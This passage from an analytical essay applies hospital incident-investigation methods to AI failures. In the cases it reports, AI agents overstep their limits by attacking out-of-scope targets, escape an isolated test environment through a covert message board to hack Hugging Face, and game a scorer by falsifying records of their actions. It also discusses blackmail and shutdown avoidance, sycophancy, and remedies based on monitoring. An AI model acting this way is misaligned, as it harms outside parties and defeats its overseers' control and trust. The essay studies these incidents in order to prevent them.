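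Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran this incident in simulation. They edited the summary the model was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run. Even when the summary included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

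This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain statement was enough to block the original route. The warning's position may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its warnings in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders had also already become less effective after three turns.

The AISI researchers also built 100 simulated challenges, each naming an in-scope target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for Opus 5. Stating the scope was evidently not enough to keep Mythos 5 within it, though most of the other models did much better in the same surroundings. The low figures for the newest Claude models may make them look safer than they are, because these models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an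 alignment test, and that alone might have made them behave well.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion too. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's owner was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people who know the right answer may be slower to notice bad arguments for it. Reviewers who assessed the arguments without knowing the answer would not have this hindsight bias.

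### The search for an origin in training

If the model contributed, the next step is to examine its training. Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

It looked first at reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Mild forms of biased reasoning were fairly common during this stage. A model might recognise that a shortcut broke the rules but take it because the tests would not detect it. An automated classifier flagged such reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if the rewards had been encouraging the habit.

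Mythos 5 used the excuse that nothing was real in only about 0.025% of its episodes, mostly in faulty tasks on mock websites where the intended solution was unavailable. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) "anyway", which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume, when in doubt, that they are in one. This is plausible, but Anthropic trains its other models in simulations too, so simulation training alone can't explain why Mythos 5 was worse.

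Early versions of some of Anthropic's training tasks were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without them. It released the one trained without them, which employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

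The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. It later trained a copy of Mythos 5, taken from partway through training, on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. The missing tasks were probably a contributory factor, although the released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have made it less inclined to stop and ask. An AcciMap would place the decision to remove the tasks with the company's management, because somebody had weighed usability against a small warning sign and chosen usability.

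Biased reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5's average score on that scale was slightly better than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Yet in Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more inclined to act on its biased reasoning, or better able to.

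Anthropic suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards by cheating. To test this, it trained a version of Opus on 80 faulty tasks that allowed cheating. This version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

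Oversight also had gaps. Before release, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

### When alarming behaviour has a benign explanation

The September diagnosis does not fit a pattern in earlier research. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues for "model forensics", which means investigating why a model did something alarming. It lists ten cases in which behaviour that looked sinister turned out to have a more innocent cause.

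In one of these cases, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down because they were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared when researchers told them which took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were planning to delete it. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

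The essay distinguishes misalignment, in which a model knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it causes harm without realising. The same behaviour can fit several motives, so investigators have to derive a different prediction from each and test it. For example, the model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes bypassed a check on its code instead of fixing the errors it found. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if the motive was laziness. If the model was also hiding its conduct, it should have chosen a narrower review of its work after cheating, but it never did.

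The ten cases are a good reason to investigate before raising the alarm, but they were chosen for the essay to make that point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. The essay also warns that when an edit to a transcript has no effect, the edit may have been too weak. For example, Anthropic's signs that the internet was real did not change what Mythos 5 did, but a plainer statement did.

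By the essay's definitions, Opus 4.7 mostly made a mistake, because it wrongly assumed that it had permission. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Its contradictory answers suggest that it dismissed a warning sign without checking, which is worse than a mistake, but they do not establish that it acted knowingly. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to hide its actions from the company.

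Part of the disagreement is about words, since both accounts describe a model that tries too hard to complete its task. The essay counts Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as a benign case because the model's excessive actions came from an overzealous drive to finish the user's task. Anthropic's September report cites the same behaviour as an earlier instance of recklessness, which it calls a form of misalignment.

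It is more useful to ask which remedy would work. The essay argues that a simple block on dangerous actions should be enough for a confused model, but that a model intending to subvert its overseers will find a way around it. Anthropic ran a similar test by applying its coding product's automatic blocks to the transcripts. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried again with small variations, which were also blocked. It attempted nothing more sophisticated in the few reruns Anthropic made, so blocking would probably have contained it, but only if the blocks kept working for as long as the model kept trying.

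## Causes at several levels: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to search its own records, and was larger than any of the four incidents Anthropic found there. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and the now-public GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work alone for hours or days. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. Some turned a shared internal service into a message board, got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging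 Face the next day, and admitted responsibility on 21 July.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They describe causes in training, in the design of the test, in the safeguards around it, and in how staff handled warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents had understood and chosen. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine training or safeguards.

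### Habits learned in training

OpenAI used AI monitors to read the chains of thought from earlier training. In a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly explored systems outside their tasks. One agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but its interface had no option for this. It searched its surroundings, took control of the machine, and changed the time. Another had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, briefly wondered whether this was allowed, and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Training rewarded both agents, which made similar behaviour more likely.

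The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during this run, but serious forms, such as passing data, rose sharply. Some of the earliest messages came from agents with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking any other agent to upload it. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks they extended this behaviour to unofficial channels.

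These trends make training a likely contributory factor, but they do not show how much it contributed. OpenAI reports no experiment like Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5, and its charts cover only part of one run.

Training also interacted with a fault in the infrastructure. The research model was in training while the message board existed, so it could learn to use the board. On 5 July, staff took the shared service offline, then rebuilt it, which wiped the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the following evening. Repairing the service could not remove a habit the model had already learned from the fault. An investigator who looked only at the infrastructure would have found two security holes in the same service and missed the learned habit that connected them.

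Training does not explain why the attack grew out of this particular test, or why most agents took no part. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### Tests with no way out

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some OpenAI model had solved.

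An unsolved task may still be possible. But according to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be hacked through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. Since this is more than the 22% of tasks left unsolved, either the estimate is too high or models had reached some of their earlier correct answers in other ways.

OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning effort than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. But an impossible task was not enough on its own to cause the behaviour. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have received an unsolved one, and most of them never used the board.

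The agents' motive was stranger than it first appeared. In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", in a statement quoted by Ingram, in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*. Yet within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. (An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.)

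OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

This affects which remedy to choose. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Keeping the solutions out of reach, the remedy this suggests, would not have stopped agents that already had the answers. Telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked might have removed their main reason for the attack, but they would then have cheated successfully and OpenAI would have overestimated their skill. A better remedy would be to give agents an acceptable way to stop, like the quit command in Anthropic's reruns. OpenAI has not reported a similar experiment.

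### Protections left switched off

OpenAI's public products have protections that the tests lacked. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts include instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but had not connected them to the tests.

Some of this was deliberate, because a classifier that blocks hacking would make it impossible to measure how well a model hacks. But this reason does not apply to a monitor, which can alert staff without making the model worse at the task, and it applies only weakly to an instruction to leave outsiders alone.

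After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's ordinary system prompt and harness could reduce these attempts more than 100-fold. This is the closest OpenAI came to a removal test, but the company does not name the model it tested. It had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the result may come from another one. OpenAI calls a similar result with Codex, its coding product, preliminary.

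It is unclear which part of the production set-up made the difference. The ExploitGym instructions already told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders cannot compare the test's instructions with those in ChatGPT.

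OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors based on this incident, so they should be good at detecting it. An alert also doesn't stop anything unless staff act on it, and they had already received one in June and let the test continue.

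### Warnings that did not reach the right people

An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scans to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

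A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control. They blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed two days later.

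In CAST's terms, these leaders lacked feedback. They had evidence of a security flaw, and they fixed it. If they had known that agents had been cooperating since May, they would have had reason to ask what the model had learned and whether it would look for another route. The same harm then happened in a different way, as with the second wrong lens. The decision still looks risky given what they did know, because agents taking over a company's internal service is alarming whether or not the agents communicate with one another.

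OpenAI has not explained why the warnings went no further. In its technical report, it acknowledges that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account uses the stronger "should". Under the VA's rule, this lapse is a cause only if somebody had a duty to act. "Should" suggests that somebody did, but in August OpenAI was still defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who could stop a run.

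Better escalation would probably have prevented this attack. But if OpenAI had investigated only escalation, it would have kept a model that had learned to cheat and a test that encouraged cheating.

### What the agents knew

Despite these findings, Wijk and colleagues' evidence makes it hard to blame the incident only on how the agents were set up. Mythos 5 had maintained that its targets were simulated, but these agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that it was outside the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

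Ethical doubts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others to consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack at all. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in.

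None of the agents alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these noted that they had no obvious way to do so, which suggests giving agents a channel for reporting problems. This would be an easy remedy, but OpenAI's plan doesn't include it. Agents might rarely use the channel, because those that mentioned the difficulty did not look for a way round it.

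The agents also tried to hide their cheating. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents ran small tests of a method for falsifying the record of their actions. They nearly always wrote that their aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and rarely wrote about deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but an investigator depends on the same records and could also be misled.

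Reward hacking, OpenAI's main label for the behaviour, explains only part of it. An agent that wanted only a high score would not sacrifice its own chances, yet some ended their runs or risked breaking their own targets to get information for the others. Many had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But one agent with a large budget left for its task also agreed to sacrifice its chances after others pressed it to. Training in collaboration might explain these sacrifices better than rewards for cheating do, though nobody has tested that.

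Other agents' messages could override an agent's own judgement. In OpenAI's example, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Messages from other agents had much the same effect as the dog owner's hint to the garden-shop chatbot, though ordinary user interaction played almost no part because no person was chatting with these agents.

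### Is OpenAI's account too prosaic?

Critics think OpenAI has explained an alarming event as a series of ordinary engineering problems. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi also sees failures of infrastructure and supervision, but considers "a total failure of alignment training" the most important. The argument is that large companies will always have some broken tasks, undiscovered security flaws and missed alerts, so a model that behaves well only without them is unsafe. Penalising each kind of cheating as it appears may also leave the inclination to cheat intact.

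OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Critics make a good case that the three were connected, because impossible tasks led persistent agents to look for help, and they found one another. The incident also involved more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. On 19 July, a different research model, with different later training, used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of the shared service.

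Still, OpenAI's evidence allows a partial reply. OpenAI does cover training in its account, and names four patterns of misalignment. But if changing the prompt and harness can cut the behaviour more than 100-fold, then these models' surroundings greatly affect what they do. OpenAI can change those surroundings now, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that behaves well in every situation.

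But a 100-fold reduction may be too small when a company runs this many agents. Applied to the 700 that joined the attack, it would leave up to seven. A single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials, and a single agent was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The calculation is crude, because the agents influenced one another and seven might never have organised an attack. Still, it gives a company reason to change the model's inclinations as well as its surroundings.

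Some commentators prefer an even more mundane explanation, weak security. The agents also used accounts on several other services, and a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that in some cases "the front door was left open". Publicly exposed passwords did help the agents, but the outside services' weak security doesn't explain why the agents were trying to get in at all.

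### Strong and weak remedies

The table applies the hospital ranking to OpenAI's main remedies as they stood on 26 August.

| Strength | Remedy | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Removed the shared service from the research environment | Infrastructure |
| Strong | Blocked ExploitGym from running and locked away the research model | Test design and training |
| Strong | Isolating risky code in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls | Safeguards |
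| Intermediate | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all tool-using training and tests for models at least as capable as Sol, with alerts to staff | Safeguards |
| Intermediate | Rewarding models for stopping at broken tasks and distrusting unauthorised instructions | Training |
| Weak | Clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run | Escalation |

Some of these placements are debatable, such as ranking OpenAI's monitoring above weak actions like the alarms in the MRI example. It deserves the higher place because, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds, which would be a strong action once it works.

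Retraining a model is the hardest measure to rank. Like redesigning equipment, it changes every copy at once, but like staff training, it may not hold up in unfamiliar situations. An intermediate ranking seems fair until OpenAI shows how well the training works.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A pause removes the hazard completely, but only until training resumes.

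The strongest remedies thus deal with the network and the particular test, while the weakest deal with the failure to pass on warnings. New rules might not have helped on 27 June, when staff understood much of what the agents were doing but misjudged its importance. Automatic shutdown would address that failure better. The plan also includes teaching models to stop at impossible tasks, but it lists no step for finding such tasks before a test begins. For ExploitGym, OpenAI could at least have flagged the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

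Under hospital guidelines, OpenAI would also need an outcome measure. It already has one in its new test of how often models compromise infrastructure, and could publish the results for each new model. The outside evidence so far is not encouraging. OpenAI said in August that it was already building many of its alignment improvements into its next generation of models, but GPT-6 Astra tried to attack outsiders in many of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. These results show that the isolation and monitoring are still necessary, but not that the new training failed, since an earlier model might have done worse.

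## When a user or an employee is named as the cause

OpenAI had no user to blame for the Hugging Face attack, because no member of the public took part in it. But when a consumer chatbot fails, somebody has usually typed the messages, rated the answers or edited the instructions, and the company can name that person as the cause. This kind of explanation is familiar in hospitals, where a nurse or surgeon was often the last person to act before the patient was hurt.

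### The second story

Patient safety specialists generally treat human error as the starting point of an investigation. *A medical department with memory* (Cohen and Patel, 2021) contrasts the "first story" of an incident, in which somebody's error is the cause, with a deeper "second story", which explains what the person saw, knew and was trying to do, and so why the action made sense at the time. In HSSIB's wrong-lens case, the first story is that the surgeon overrode the software. The second is that he assumed the software was broken because it had rejected his choice four times without displaying a reason.

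Cohen and Patel give an example from aviation. In January 2009, an airliner leaving New York hit a flock of birds and lost thrust in both engines, and the pilots ditched it in the Hudson River. Simulations showed that they could have landed at either of two airports, but only if they had decided to do so immediately after the bird strike. When the simulations included a 35-second delay for the pilots to work out what had happened, the landings failed. An investigator who left out this delay would have wrongly concluded that the pilots made an error.

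The second story depends on what people are willing to tell an investigator. Cohen and Patel advise interviewing staff one at a time, without their supervisors, and asking "What led you to...?" rather than "Why did you...?", because "why" tends to make people defensive. An RCA team can still ask "why" repeatedly when it analyses the answers.

### Just culture

Looking for the second story does not mean excusing everyone. Just culture is an approach to accountability that tries to treat staff fairly without punishing honest mistakes. It usually separates three kinds of behaviour:

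- A slip is unintended, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one beside it. The hospital should support the nurse and store the vials apart.
- A risky habit is a choice whose danger the person no longer notices, such as skipping the wristband check because the scanner is slow. The hospital should coach the nurse and fix the scanner.
- Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, such as operating while drunk. This calls for discipline.

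The category depends on what the person knew and chose, and not on how badly the patient was hurt.

Many hospitals apply these distinctions with a decision chart. A manager answers questions such as whether the employee knowingly broke a rule and whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same, and the answers lead to a verdict. Peerally and colleagues object that such charts can make every action look either acceptable or unacceptable, and leave out the messy conditions in which staff acted. For example, four surgeons told HSSIB that they could not follow the national rule on checking lens calculations. If a chart's only question were whether a surgeon knowingly broke that rule, a manager using it would blame anyone who worked in the usual way.

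Charts do at least make managers ask the same questions about everybody. In the heparin case, the hospital dismissed an anaesthetist after an influential surgeon complained. With a chart, somebody might have had to ask whether another anaesthetist could have made the same error.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff clearly saw the problem. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

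OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and in *2nd May 2025* he compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

The second account describes how OpenAI trained the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also made other changes, including some to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

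The first story would be that users enjoyed flattery and got more of it, which is partly true. But a user who pressed the thumbs-up button was rating a single answer, and OpenAI decided to turn those ratings into rewards for a model whose product had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI did not blame users, and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. The case also shows that user interaction and training can overlap, since users' ratings in one month shaped the model they used later.

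Oversight failed as well. The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

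The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to get them. A model that had learned to please people rather than be honest would therefore tend to pass.

Hindsight makes it easy to say that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, so a systems investigator would ask how often testers feel that something is slightly off before a launch that turns out well. The warning carried little information if they feel this every time, but ignoring it was a serious lapse if they rarely do. The investigator would also ask what the testers reported, whether any of them could delay the launch, what the downsides of a delay would have been, and why the research on sycophancy had not yet led to a launch test.

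OpenAI called its explanation of the training an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal mattered. It is also unknown how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

Restoring the old version was a strong action. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. The test is the more dependable remedy, because the other still requires somebody to delay a launch on a hunch.

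### Grok and the unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. According to the statement quoted by Gizmodo, the change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had "circumvented" xAI's review process and that the company had reversed it.

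This is a plausible technical diagnosis, since the behaviour changed when the instructions did, which places the immediate cause in the deployment context. But it is only a first story of how xAI let this happen. Under the VA's rules of causation, a breach of procedure must have a preceding cause, and xAI named none. If one person could get round the review and change what Grok told the public, the review depended on people choosing to use it.

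xAI had also given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. Investigators should therefore ask what the company changed after February and why this did not prevent the change in May. They would also want to know how many people could edit the live prompt, whether an edit alerted anybody, and how often staff skipped the review to make urgent fixes.

The answers would determine how to judge the person responsible. If staff routinely skipped the review, the bypass was a risky habit, though the political content of the edit would still need explaining. If one employee deliberately misused their access to spread a political message, discipline would be appropriate. If a manager had asked for the change, "unauthorized" would be misleading. The public record doesn't favour any of these possibilities. xAI withheld the person's identity and motive, and Engadget's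 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company also did not say what happened to the staff involved.

xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. This would be a strong action if the software now blocks unreviewed edits, but a weak one if xAI has only restated the rule. The company also began posting Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, provided the posted prompt is the one Grok is using.

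### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September, and over the following months he confided in it about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

In its court response, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said that if anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also cited its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The response also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said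 that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

Adam's parents attribute his death to the product's design. In Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They name several causes:

- ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, its human-like language and its sycophancy made him dependent on it.
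- In May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to help users "feel heard" and not to end the conversation. It loosened its rules again in February 2025.
- OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation.
- OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and apparently tested the model mostly on single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm measure in such tests but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations.

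These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the family's account.

Misuse is a poor explanation here, even if Adam did break the policy. A ban in the terms of use is a weak action, because it relies on a teenager in crisis remembering and obeying it. His use is also hard to describe as "unforeseeable". In its account of the sycophancy episode, written three weeks after his death, OpenAI mentioned that it tests how its models answer questions about suicide. After suicides on its mental health wards, the VA removed hazards and did not treat the patients as having misused the ward.

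In fairness to OpenAI, a court filing has a different purpose from a postmortem, and defence lawyers commonly list every argument that might succeed. A systems analysis should also consider Adam's state of mind and the people around him as possible contributory factors. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the family quoted selected parts of his chats, which need more context.

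The family's complaint is not an investigation either, and some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the late-April update, which it released two weeks after Adam died. Earlier versions may have had the same fault. The complaint also links the looser rules of February 2025 to a steep rise in his use of ChatGPT, but his worsening condition could also have caused that rise.

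A systems investigator would probably begin by asking whether anyone at OpenAI received the flagged messages and had the authority to act on them. If no one received them, they were like the garden shop's unread complaints. But better monitoring of single messages might not have been enough. According to the lawsuit, the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, was scored at 0% for self-harm risk. The software apparently scored it without using the months of conversation before it.

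The investigator would then examine the instructions and the length of the conversations. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement, published on the day the family sued, that parts of a model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI could test this by resampling the model's replies from several points in Adam's chats with the memory switched off, with the old refusal rule, or without the earlier messages, and seeing whether they became safer. This could show what shaped ChatGPT's replies, but not whether different replies would have saved his life.

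The old rule was not obviously better either. A flat refusal might lead one person to talk to a parent but leave another with nobody to talk to. An investigator would need to consult clinicians before recommending a return to that rule.

The public cannot settle these questions because each side has chosen which parts of the record to present. OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI has also introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress. Unlike a usage policy, an alert involves another person, though it helps only families who have set up the controls.

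### Where the lawsuits stand

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and they remained undecided. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

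State governments have also sued. Florida filed its case in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

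The state suits depend less on what caused any one death. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding how much ChatGPT, its instructions or anything else contributed to Adam's death. A verdict in either set of cases would decide legal liability, which is separate from learning what to change.

### When a person deserves the blame

Some users do misuse chatbots deliberately. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and that a judge ordered it to stay blocked. If her allegations are true, he is to blame for the threats, and blocking his account is a sensible remedy. If OpenAI treated every such case as a design fault, it could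 end up restricting ChatGPT for everyone. A ban on discussing suicide, for instance, would also affect novelists, students and bereaved relatives.

Even so, blaming the user doesn't settle whether the company's oversight was adequate. OpenAI says it acted when it was first told of the situation, while the woman's lawyer, who also represents the Raines, says it had refused to act for months. Misuse is also predictable when a product has many users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 meant to hurt somebody, that was 500 people a week. A company can be fairly sure that such users exist, even though it can't identify them in advance.

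Critics of blame-free investigation also worry that reports naming no one can protect people who behaved badly. Peerally and colleagues accept that most errors come from faults in the system, but they think it is clearly wrong to leave out accountability when investigators find neglect or a blatant transgression. They want clear rules on when investigators must refer someone to a regulator or the courts.

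This worry applies to both the Grok and the GPT-4o cases. xAI blamed an unidentified person's action, which protects that person and anyone who may have given the order. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch", which is more candid but does not show who overrode the testers or whether that person had good reasons. Both companies could have done better without publishing a name, by stating the decision-maker's role, what that person knew, and whether the company had referred the matter to a separate disciplinary process.

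An investigator can reasonably name a person's conduct as a cause when there is evidence of what the person knew and intended, and when others in the same position would probably have acted differently. The report should still explain why nothing stopped the person. If the person who changed Grok's prompt acted out of malice, xAI would be right to dismiss them, but it would still need to prevent other employees from bypassing the review.

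## Who investigates and with what access

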